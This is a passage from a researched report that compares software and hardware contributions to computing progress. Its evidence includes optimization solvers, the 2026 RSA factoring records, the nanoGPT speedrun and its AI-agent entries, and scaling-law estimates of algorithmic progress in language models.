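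The longest record comes from Robert Bixby, a founder of the companies behind two leading commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi. He compared successive releases on the same hardware. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that mixed-integer solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015 from software alone, or a doubling about every 15 months. The improvements included better rules for splitting problems, "cutting planes" that remove fractional answers without removing any valid whole-number ones, preprocessing, and faster linear programming inside the solver. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) stresses that no single technique explains the progress.

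*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reviews 21 years of these comparisons and notes that they may overstate or understate the gains. Bixby had an incentive to show large gains because he designed the benchmark and analyzed the results while running the solver company Gurobi. But the tests also limited search time, and old solvers probably reached the limit more often, which would make the measured gains too small. For example, if the limit is 10,000 seconds and a problem would take the old solver a million seconds and the new one ten, the true speed-up is 100,000 times but the measured speed-up is only 1,000 times.

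The most quoted figure in this field comes from a single production-planning model. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report to the US president by a council of science advisers, cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. Grötschel attributed this 43-million-fold improvement to processors that were about 1,000 times faster and algorithms that were about 43,000 times faster.

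The 82-year figure is an extrapolation, since nobody ran the 1988 software for that long. The example is also far from typical, and people repeat examples like it because they are extreme. For linear programming as a whole, Bixby estimated that between 1988 and 2004 software became about 3,300 times faster and machines about 1,600 times faster. Grötschel's hardware factor is close to Bixby's, but his software factor is 13 times as large.

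*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Thorsten Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a later and more sober estimate. Hardware became about 20 times faster. Better software made linear programming about nine times faster and mixed-integer programming about 50 times faster, for total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000. A mixed-integer solver repeatedly runs a linear one, so it benefits from much of the linear gain. If it benefited from the full ninefold gain, the remaining techniques contributed a factor of five or six.

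A 50-fold gain in two decades is about 23% a year, whereas Bixby's series works out at 76% a year. The difference may be partly real, since Bixby's series includes the 1990s, but some of it probably comes from how the two studies treat problems that the old software could not solve. A speed-up cannot be calculated if the old program never finishes. Koch and colleagues warned that their averages considerably underestimate algorithmic progress for this reason, since modern solvers finish many problems in seconds that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time. They also found that speed-ups varied very widely from one problem to the next.

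For someone who owns an old computer, the newly solvable problems may matter more than the average speed-up. But none of these factors measures how well a 2020 solver would run in a 2001 machine's memory. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites Bixby's observation, in his history of the field, that greater computing power made it possible to implement more advanced algorithms. Some of the software gain therefore depended on hardware, as it did in chess.

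### Factoring large numbers

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. RSA encryption relies on this being hard for a product of two large primes. In the 1990s and 2000s the company RSA published such products as challenges. Some are named by their number of decimal digits (RSA-260) and others by their number of bits (RSA-896, which has 270 digits).

The best general factoring methods look for two numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to be factored. N then divides (x − y)(x + y), and the greatest common divisor of N and x − y is often a factor. For N = 91, 10² leaves a remainder of 9, which is 3². The difference 10 − 3 is 7, and 91 = 7 × 13. For a large N, a program finds such a pair by collecting many "relations", numbers that split entirely into small primes, and multiplying some of them so that every prime appears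 an even number of times.

The quadratic sieve, the leading method until the mid-1990s, looks for relations among the values of a quadratic polynomial. The number field sieve, which replaced it, works in more complicated number systems, where the values that have to split are smaller when N is large. Their approximate costs are

quadratic sieve: exp[(ln N)^(1/2) × (ln ln N)^(1/2)]

number field sieve: exp[1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

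The important change is the fall in the exponent of ln N from 1/2 to 1/3, because ln N is proportional to the number of digits. The formulas give the following growth in computation, relative to what the same method needs for a 100-digit number.

| Digits | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 155 | 33,000 | 2,900 |
| 270 | 1.2 trillion | 660 million |

At 100 digits, the two methods are nearly equally fast in practice. Januszewski and Heinrichs (2026), in *CUDA-MPQS*, timed both in the same open-source package, CADO-NFS, and got 292 seconds for the quadratic sieve and 263 for the number field sieve. If we treat them as equal at that size, the formulas imply that the number field sieve needs about 1/1,900 as much computation at 270 digits. This is an unusually clear example of a gain that depends on scale. The figure of 1,900 is rough. Boudot, Gaudry and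 colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, caution that the number field sieve formula omits terms large enough to hide substantial speed-ups or slowdowns.

Januszewski and Heinrichs also ran, in effect, half a swap experiment by testing an old method on new machines. They rewrote the quadratic sieve for graphics processors (GPUs) and factored the 155-digit RSA-155, the largest number anyone has factored with that method, in 700.6 GPU-hours. Other researchers had factored the same number with the newer number field sieve in 1999. The quadratic sieve took another 27 years of better hardware, along with better programming, to match that result.

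The amount of computing used has differed, though. The 2026 record for the number field sieve took about 30 GPU-years. At the growth rate Januszewski and Heinrichs measured, and assuming similar GPUs, the quadratic sieve would reach about 190 digits with that much computing, compared with the number field sieve's 270.

Smaller improvements continued within the number field sieve. In work published in 2020, Boudot and colleagues factored the 240-digit RSA-240 in about 1,000 core-years (one core-year is one processor core running for a year). They also solved a discrete logarithm problem of the same size, a related task that uses a version of the sieve. Collecting relations for this discrete logarithm took 25% less time than for the previous, smaller record of 2016, on similar hardware. By the cost formula, the larger problem should have taken about 2.25 times as long as the smaller one. Dividing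 2.25 by 0.75 gives an algorithmic gain of about three, which came from known but little-used techniques and a careful choice of settings.

### The factoring records of 2026

*New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 on September 3, 2026, breaking the 250-digit factoring record set in 2020. The calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, at an estimated cost of $414,000, according to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo). Lu used an existing algorithm, the number field sieve. With the help of AI coding agents, he adapted the CADO-NFS software to run its most demanding steps on GPUs, which he estimated cut the practical cost of collecting relations about tenfold.

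Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with the company's model Claude (Weis, *RSA-896*, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the work ran on idle GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that it took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, and again consisted of adapting existing software. Thirty GPU-years is about 2.2 times the computing used for RSA-260, while the formula for the computing required predicts a factor of 2.6. If the GPUs were comparable, the two projects were about equally efficient.

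*Is RSA broken?*, a monitoring site, describes these records as "faster engineering, not a math break". The tenfold saving is hard to attribute to software or hardware alone, because the old program could not do this work on GPUs and the new code is useless without them. In a swap experiment, the whole saving would come from making both changes together, so any division of the credit is a convention.

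The GPUs that factored RSA-896 were already installed and had spare time, but they lacked a suitable program. Writing one required no new mathematics. Part of the unused capability of existing hardware could therefore be reached with known methods that nobody has yet adapted to it.

New mathematics may add to this. Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms*, which challenges solvers to beat the leading methods by a clear margin, still listed the problem as unsolved in mid-2026. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents found a cheaper way to factor these keys in November, though 2048-bit keys remained secure. Later that month, rumors spread of a far larger breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) names a set of AI-generated papers from Google as a likely source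 of the rumors. One security executive explained that the papers prove the number field sieve's running time without unproven assumptions but do not make the sieve faster.

### Surveys of many problems

Fields with a well-known record of progress may be exceptional. Katja Grace looked at a wider range in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covers SAT, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or between a third and a half of the combined gains. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years.

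Rates of improvement differed greatly. Some mixed-integer solvers roughly doubled in speed every year, while SAT solvers in competitions improved by 5 to 15% a year. Over 20 years, doubling annually makes a solver about a million times faster, while improving by 10% a year makes it less than seven times faster. Grace found that the factoring record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose 10,000-fold. She could not determine how much of the record's growth was due to hardware.

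Grace also found direct evidence of selection. SAT progress looked much faster in surveys that used problems chosen after the fact than it did in the competitions. Mixed-integer programming had drawn attention because it had improved so much, and other people had picked the physics simulations to show the value of better software.

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson tried to avoid this bias in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 "algorithm families", each containing the known algorithms for one problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to change what people could use them for. For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43% of families had improved at least as fast as hardware.

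A family of algorithms may stagnate because nobody has found a better one or because no better one exists. Sorting a list by comparing pairs of items needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort achieved that in 1945. Better programming can still save a constant factor, but existing hardware has no large untapped capacity for this kind of sorting. The count of stagnant families does not distinguish such cases from those where researchers are stuck.

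Sherry and Thompson's survey compared how the number of steps grows with input size in the worst case, which can differ from performance in practice. In linear programming, the older simplex method can take exponentially many steps on contrived examples. The ellipsoid method, introduced in the 1970s, never does, so it counts as a major advance by this measure. But according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation of the ellipsoid method has performed satisfactorily, and practitioners got their remarkable results from new versions of the simplex method. Clause learning, by contrast, transformed SAT solvers without removing their exponential worst case. Some algorithm families that appear stagnant in the survey may therefore have improved a good deal in practice, and some apparent breakthroughs may have had no practical effect.

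### Comparing the fields

The table collects the estimates that separate software from hardware, with one row for chess.

| Field | Period | Hardware factor | Software factor | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2013–2021 | 8 | 32 | Extra compute Stockfish 3 needed to equal Stockfish 13 |
| SAT | About 1999–2019 | 53 → 80 problems solved | 53 → 94 problems solved | Full swap on two real machines |
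| Linear programming | 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 | Bixby's estimate for the field |
| One production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 | Grötschel's example, extrapolated |
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | Average of old against new solvers |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | Average of old against new solvers |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1991–2015 | Held fixed | 780,000 | Successive commercial releases |
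| Discrete logarithms | 2016–2019 | About 1 | About 3 | Two records on similar hardware, adjusted for size |
| Factoring, 270 digits | Change of method | Held fixed | About 1,900 | Cost formulas, starting level at 100 digits |
| Factoring | 2020–2026 | 10 jointly with software | 10 jointly with hardware | Lu's estimate of the saving in relation collection |

In the five rows with separate factors for hardware and software, software accounts for between 42 and 63% of the doublings, and the SAT results fall in the same range. The agreement is striking given how different the tasks are, but it does not establish that software generally contributes half. People keep long benchmark records where progress is worth recording, and developers keep improving programs that customers pay for, so a table of this kind leaves out problems that people gave up on. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of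 Neural Networks* points out that linear programming held commercial interest for much longer than some of the other optimization problems Grace examined.

Time limits and unsolvable problems hide some of software's gains, which affects the size of the factors within a field but doesn't make the choice of fields more representative. Sherry and Thompson's evidence suggests that algorithms for a problem picked at random from a textbook are about as likely as not to have improved little or not at all, at least in theory.

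AI attracts far more money and research than SAT or linear programming ever did, which is a reason to expect its software to behave more like the fields in the table than a randomly chosen field would. But effort does not guarantee a practical gain. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in neural networks, is among the most studied problems in computer science. Since 1969 theorists have repeatedly lowered the number of steps needed to multiply very large matrices, but most of these methods save time only on matrices far too big for any real computer, and ordinary software still mainly uses the schoolbook method.

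## Retraining neural networks to an old score

A chess program or a SAT solver is ready to use once written, so experimenters can test an old version on a new machine. A neural network must first be trained, and training usually accounts for most of its cost. Running a finished network from 2012 on a new chip would show how fast the chip is, but not what it would now take to train an equally good network. To find that out, experimenters pick a score that an old network reached, train new networks until they match it, and record the least compute or money needed.

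The measured saving depends on how experimenters set up the test. If they keep the training data fixed, any saving comes from the training program. If they can change the data, the saving also includes the benefit of better examples. The target needs a fixed test set and a rule about how many runs must pass, because two runs of the same program produce slightly different networks. On a fixed machine, time is a good measure of the resources used, but if the hardware varies too, experimenters have to count operations or correct for hardware prices. The hardest part is counting all the resources used. Published figures usually cover the final, successful run and leave out failed attempts, compiling the program and preparing the data.

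### Image recognition

The best-known experiment of this kind is Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which also reviewed the record of optimization solvers. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. For about 79% of test images, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs on the same images and noted when each one first matched that score. They calculated the cost as

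training compute = operations per image × images per pass × number of passes

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" found that EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, needed 44 times less training compute to match the score AlexNet set in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. The paper estimated that Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement, would have cut the cost only 11-fold over those seven years. Measured in doublings, software therefore supplied about 61% of the combined progress, near the top of the range for chess and optimization. In translation between English and French, the paper found a 61-fold saving in training compute over three years.

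The 44-fold figure excludes the compute Google's researchers used in the automated search through many candidate designs that found EfficientNet-b0. AlexNet's score was also low by the standards of 2019, when a small network designed to run on little compute could match it. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much compute researchers had saved on the best networks of 2019.

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, retrained a much older network, which Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from zip codes. The original training took three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's laptop repeated it in about 90 seconds. He kept the network about the same size and tested how much modern methods and more data would each reduce its errors, rather than holding the score constant.

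| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's reconstruction | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Modern methods | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| More data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| Both | 50,000 | 1.25% |

The modern methods included a different measure of error during training, a newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network's numbers), and slightly shifted copies of the images. They also included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it memorizes less. Together they removed about 60% of the errors without slowing the finished network, but they nearly quadrupled the training time, to what would have been almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation.

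Adding data helped less and took much more computation. Karpathy made 100 passes through 50,000 images, about 30 times as many image presentations as in the original run. At the workstation's speed, that would have taken three months, not counting the work of labeling the images.

The old workstation thus had latent capability, but Karpathy soon ran out of ways to use it. A miniature vision transformer, a much later type of network, could not match the old design at that size, and several well-known inventions matter only in far larger networks. He concluded that he would eventually have needed a bigger computer. In his chess experiments, Hippke likewise found less room for improvement on the slowest machines. Karpathy's exact percentages are uncertain because the original images seem to be lost and he had to shrink images from a later collection. He also judged each change by its test errors,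 which makes the final result look slightly better than it would on new digits.

### Matching GPT-2 for $73

GPT-2, OpenAI's largest language model in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, estimates that training it cost about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. His program, nanochat, now trains a better model in 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, which costs $73 at $24 an hour for all eight.

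The target was GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calls the result a 600-fold reduction over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is a halving roughly every nine months. Within a week he had cut the time further, to 2.76 hours.

The 600-fold figure mixes cheaper hardware, better software and better data. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how it might break down:

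| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better implementation | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses. Byrnes offers them as a quick check on a broader argument and says that he has never trained a language model. Doubling the factor for algorithms and halving the one for data would give the same total.

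Only the hardware factor is easy to check. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives the peak speed of a TPU v3 device as 420 trillion operations per second, at $8 an hour. An H100 performs about 990 trillion in ordinary 16-bit training and costs $3 an hour at Karpathy's price. A dollar therefore bought about 6.3 times as many operations in 2026, close to Byrnes's figure. The remaining factor of about 94 must come from algorithms, implementation and data together. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* calculates an 11-fold hardware gain, but it uses an H100 speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which Nvidia quotes for 16-bit arithmetic in a mode that skips certain zeros. Ordinary training does not use that mode.

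The 2019 cost is the least reliable number in the comparison. Karpathy's sources are a Reddit thread and a model's description page on Hugging Face. He also writes of 32 chips, but $8 an hour was the price of a four-chip device. If OpenAI used 32 devices, the $43,000 stands. If it used 32 single chips, the cost was about $11,000 and the total reduction was about 150-fold, which leaves only a factor of 23 to attribute to software and data.

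The $73 also leaves out some of what went into nanochat. Byrnes attributes his largest factor to its training text, FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A filter trained on ratings from Llama 3 70B selected those pages, and training Llama 3 70B took thousands of times as much compute as training GPT-2. Someone with OpenAI's 2019 hardware and the nanochat code, but no large model to rate web pages, would have saved less than the comparison suggests.

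### The nanoGPT speedrun

A contest called the nanoGPT speedrun avoids most of these problems by having every entrant use the same machine and text. Entrants train a language model to a pretraining loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s, as described in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. A loss of 3.28 means that the model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 1 in 27, as a geometric average. The target comes from Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which took 45 minutes.

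Contestants may change almost anything except the streams of training and test text. They must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss meets the target. Compiling the program takes about five minutes the first time and does not count toward the measured time. Jordan later banned a compiler setting that cut that time by about three seconds but took about 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

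Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the records since January 2025, and Jordan lists the earlier ones. The table shows a selection.

| Date | Time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Better learning rate and encoding of word positions |
| October 4, 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new optimizer |
| October 14, 2024 | 15.2 min | Several updates to the network's design |
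| November 19, 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention, a faster way to relate distant words |
| January 26, 2025 | 2.93 min | Smaller batches of text |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | The latest of many small changes |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 s | A large table of word sequences, a new optimizer and cheaper arithmetic |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 s | Hints from a lookup table |

Brunborg's time of 6.7 seconds is about 400 times faster than the starting point. His change accounts for a factor of six, slightly more than all the other improvements since the start of 2025 combined. He noticed that the machine's ordinary processors were mostly idle while the GPUs did the training, so he used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On rare passages such as excerpts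 from *Moby-Dick*, the loss falls below 0.2, from between 3.4 and 4.6, although most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary text.

This is literally latent capability, since part of the machine had been doing almost nothing. But the hints also change what the contest compares. The record model of early 2025 trained on 0.73 billion tokens, while Brunborg's table draws on 37 billion. The finished system combines a network with a table and may do worse than an ordinary network with the same loss on tasks where looking up familiar phrases doesn't help. The 68-fold gain up to the 39.9-second record is a safer estimate of how much better people have become at training small networks on this machine.

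Much of the early progress came from ideas developed outside the contest. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time 31-fold. Techniques copied directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of about 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0, and new inventions for 1.6, though sorting the records takes judgment. When the contest began, known methods could already have made the same machine several times faster at this task. Similarly, the GPUs that factored RSA-896 had unused capability until someone adapted the software.

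*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that changes to the network's design contributed more than any other category. It also estimates that the number of operations fell almost as much as the training time, so better use of the chips added only a factor of about 1.1. Karpathy's program already used the hardware well, which left little room for improvement. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* finds a similar pattern in the record's fall from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025. It roughly estimates that ten changes to the model and its training saved 19 seconds, and six engineering changes saved 9 seconds.

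The 31-fold gain in 22 months, equivalent to a halving every four and a half months, overstates the speed of discovery. The starting design dated from 2019, and contestants first had to bring in what other people had learned since. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6-fold a year, less than some researchers have estimated from large collections of released models. The same method gives about 1.8-fold a year for the 39.9-second record and about 2.4-fold for Brunborg's, so a single idea can change the estimated rate considerably.

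### Records set by AI agents

Four speedrun records set between late 2025 and early 2026 credit both a person and an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks. One of these agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

The agents had more freedom in a separate track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and fixes everything except the optimizer and related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus reduced the number of steps needed to 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The saving was only 2% and relied heavily on methods people had posted publicly. When the company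 required every idea to pass a novelty check, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

People soon took back the lead, and by August 2026 they had submitted an entry with 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models that had no internet access and could not copy that entry. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, cut the baseline of 3,290 steps to 2,726 in under nine days, which was 82% of the way to the human record. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, though Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was because of the models or the narrow task.

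This was still rapid progress. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents given the code of earlier records had struggled to reproduce the next improvement, even with detailed hints. But the optimizer track covers a small part of the problem. Its human record reduces the number of steps by a factor of only 1.27 from the baseline, while Brunborg's hints made training six times faster.

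### Gains that do not carry over

Some speedrun improvements save time on this target but may be worth little to someone training a different model. One record in Brunborg's list came from ruling out impossible continuations when scoring the model, and another from adjusting a limit to suit the typical documents in FineWeb, the contest's source of text. Contestants also tune their settings over many trial runs for one size of network and one loss.

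Strict rules can also exclude useful improvements. In January 2025, when the official record was 2.99 minutes, a contestant reached the target in 2.77 by dividing the text into tokens more efficiently. The new method nearly halved the vocabulary, which left the network with less to compute. Jordan found the run interesting but did not count it as a record because the rules do not allow changes to the tokens.

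Other gains depend on the hardware. Several records use 8-bit arithmetic or FlashAttention 3, a program written for the H100's generation of chips. Earlier GPUs cannot benefit from these in the same way. The speedrun therefore shows how much unused capability the H100 had. Someone would have to repeat it on an older chip to learn how much of the gain that chip shares.

The size of the network matters as well. Jordan scaled up the version of October 18, 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. It matched that model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, for $233. Karpathy's program cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At 124 million parameters, the records of that day were between 3.4 and 3.8 times faster than the starting point. The two comparisons use different scores, but they suggest that most but not all of the gain carried over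 to a network 12 times larger. Jordan expects certain tricks to fail in larger models, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

Muon has carried over much further. Chinese developers have used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the speedrun's network. Karpathy also took many of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun. A small contest can therefore produce methods that work at large scale, but its results cannot show which ones will, and it would miss any that help only large models.

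All these experiments, apart from Karpathy's digit reader, measure how little compute a new program needs to reach an old score. An owner who wants the best model from a machine needs a test that fixes the compute and compares the scores. One track of a newer contest in the same style does this by giving each entrant two hours on eight H100s and choosing the entry with the lowest loss.

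## Estimating the rate from the record of released models

Retraining is affordable only for small networks. Researchers estimate the algorithmic gain for large ones from the record of models that companies and universities have already trained. For each model they need a release date, a score and the training compute. Developers often don't publish the compute, so researchers estimate it from the sizes of the network and its training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

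The simpler way to use these records is to fix a capability level and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Suppose that in January 2023 the least compute any model had used to score 60 on some test was 100 units, and that a model released in January 2025 scored 60 with five. The requirement fell 20-fold in two years, or about 4.5-fold a year. This method doesn't require a theory of how performance depends on compute, but it uses only the few models that set a new low, so one unusual model can change the estimate greatly.

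The estimated rate also depends on the level of performance chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated how fast the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet fell. It halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 20 days for 88%. Early designs could have reached an easy level with somewhat more compute, so later designs appear to save little there. But early designs might never have reached 88% with any amount of compute, in which case the saving has no upper limit.

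The alternative is to fit an equation that links performance, compute and date across a collection of models. The date stands in for the quality of the software. If a later model does better than an earlier one with the same compute, the fit attributes the difference to the date. Every model contributes to the estimate, even if no other model has the same score, but the estimate is unreliable if the assumed equation is wrong.

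### Fitting the ImageNet record

Erdil and Besiroglu used an equation of this kind for ImageNet, starting from a collection of 124 models:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₁ + a_year × (year − 2012) + a_compute × ln(compute)

D = b₁ + b_year × (year − 2012) + b_data × ln(number of images)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C and D represent effective compute and effective data. C rises by a_year each year even if compute stays the same, and by a_compute × ln 2 whenever compute doubles. Software progress therefore raises C as much as one doubling of compute every (a_compute / a_year) × ln 2 years. The central estimates, 0.154 for a_compute and 0.159 for a_year, give about eight months. Refitting the equation to random resamples of the data gave an average of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

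This rate is faster than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found by retraining networks to AlexNet's score. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that AlexNet's score was an easy target. Retraining old and new designs with the same modern software libraries also leaves out any improvement in the libraries, which the historical record includes.

They also used the averaging rule from the chess analysis to divide the credit for higher accuracy. Software accounted for 25 to 70% of the improvement, depending on which two models they compared, and its share was larger in the early years. Almost all of software's contribution came from better use of compute. The estimated improvement in the use of data was too small to distinguish from zero.

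### A scaling law with a date in it

For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to text. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size and its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and the other letters are constants. Ho's team then let the two reducible terms shrink steadily with time, where t is the number of years since a reference date:

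L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

A halving time follows in three steps. After t years, better software has divided the data term by e^(β_year × t). More data would have done the same if D had grown by a factor of e^((β_year / β) × t), because the equation raises D to the power β. Setting that factor equal to 2 gives the time in which software doubles the value of the data:

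T_D = (β / β_year) × ln 2

The same reasoning for parameters gives

T_N = (α / α_year) × ln 2

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute:

1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D

For example, if software doubled the value of data every 12 months and the value of parameters every 28 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss would halve in the same time.

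Ho's team collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had all the necessary information for 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, with losses on three standard collections of text. The team used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers would not dominate the result. They estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

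That interval makes the result look more certain than it is. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and preferred one that predicted models left out of the fitting well. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months (interval 1.5 to 17.6). In the conference version of the paper, the preferred equation gives 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3), and all the versions together give 7.5 (95% interval 1.7 to 22.5). Epoch AI reports that a later recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate of about threefold a year but widened the interval to 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

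The main difficulty, as with historical chess ratings, is that software and compute improved together, so the data contain little information about which of them lowered the loss. Equations in which the gain depends on scale fitted almost as well as the preferred equation, so this record cannot rule out such a dependence.

At the estimated rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would amount to 22,000-fold. The team estimates that physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, which puts software's share of the combined doublings at about 42%, at the low end of the range for chess and optimization. But no pair of models in the collection shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The team warns that its work is not evidence that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger one.

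They also estimated that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the compute requirement about 7-fold (95% interval 3 to 46). That is equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Pretraining loss is a narrow measure of capability, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as capability minus difficulty increases. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

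They then related capability to training compute, F:

capability = k × ln F + b

The parameter k measures how much capability rises when a developer adds compute without changing the software, and b measures the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb / k). Estimates of k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way, averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

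Twelve models therefore determine k, and the estimated gain depends on which of the three generations is used: 5-fold a year for the first, 4-fold for Llama 2 and 20-fold for Llama 3.1. Extra compute raised capability less in Llama 3.1 than in the other two, so more of the general progress is attributed to software. Ho and colleagues found no explanation for the difference and give an overall range of 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the best software at each date instead of the most capable ones, the estimate rose to 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

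Δb itself estimates how much more capability the same training compute yields after a year. A rise of 0.3 is about half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The most capable models improved by 0.55 a year in total, so software contributed slightly more than half. The range for the software contribution, 0.1 to 0.5, is much narrower than the range for the compute saving, because a small error in k greatly changes e^(Δb / k).

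### Catching up with existing models

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher, which Epoch AI includes in a list of published rates. Scher applied the fixed-level method to models released between 2023 and 2025, tracking the least compute needed to reach every fifth point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median fall in compute was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by Scher's confidence in each level was about 57-fold, usually rounded to 60.

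Scher calls this the rate of catching up and distinguishes it from the rate of software improvement at the frontier. Catching up begins after a developer reaches a new level of capability, perhaps using more compute than necessary. Later developers know that the level is attainable, may know roughly how the first developer reached it, and can distill that developer's model into smaller ones. The catch-up rate is relevant to what owners of modest hardware can do with it, and the frontier rate to the best result that existing hardware could produce.

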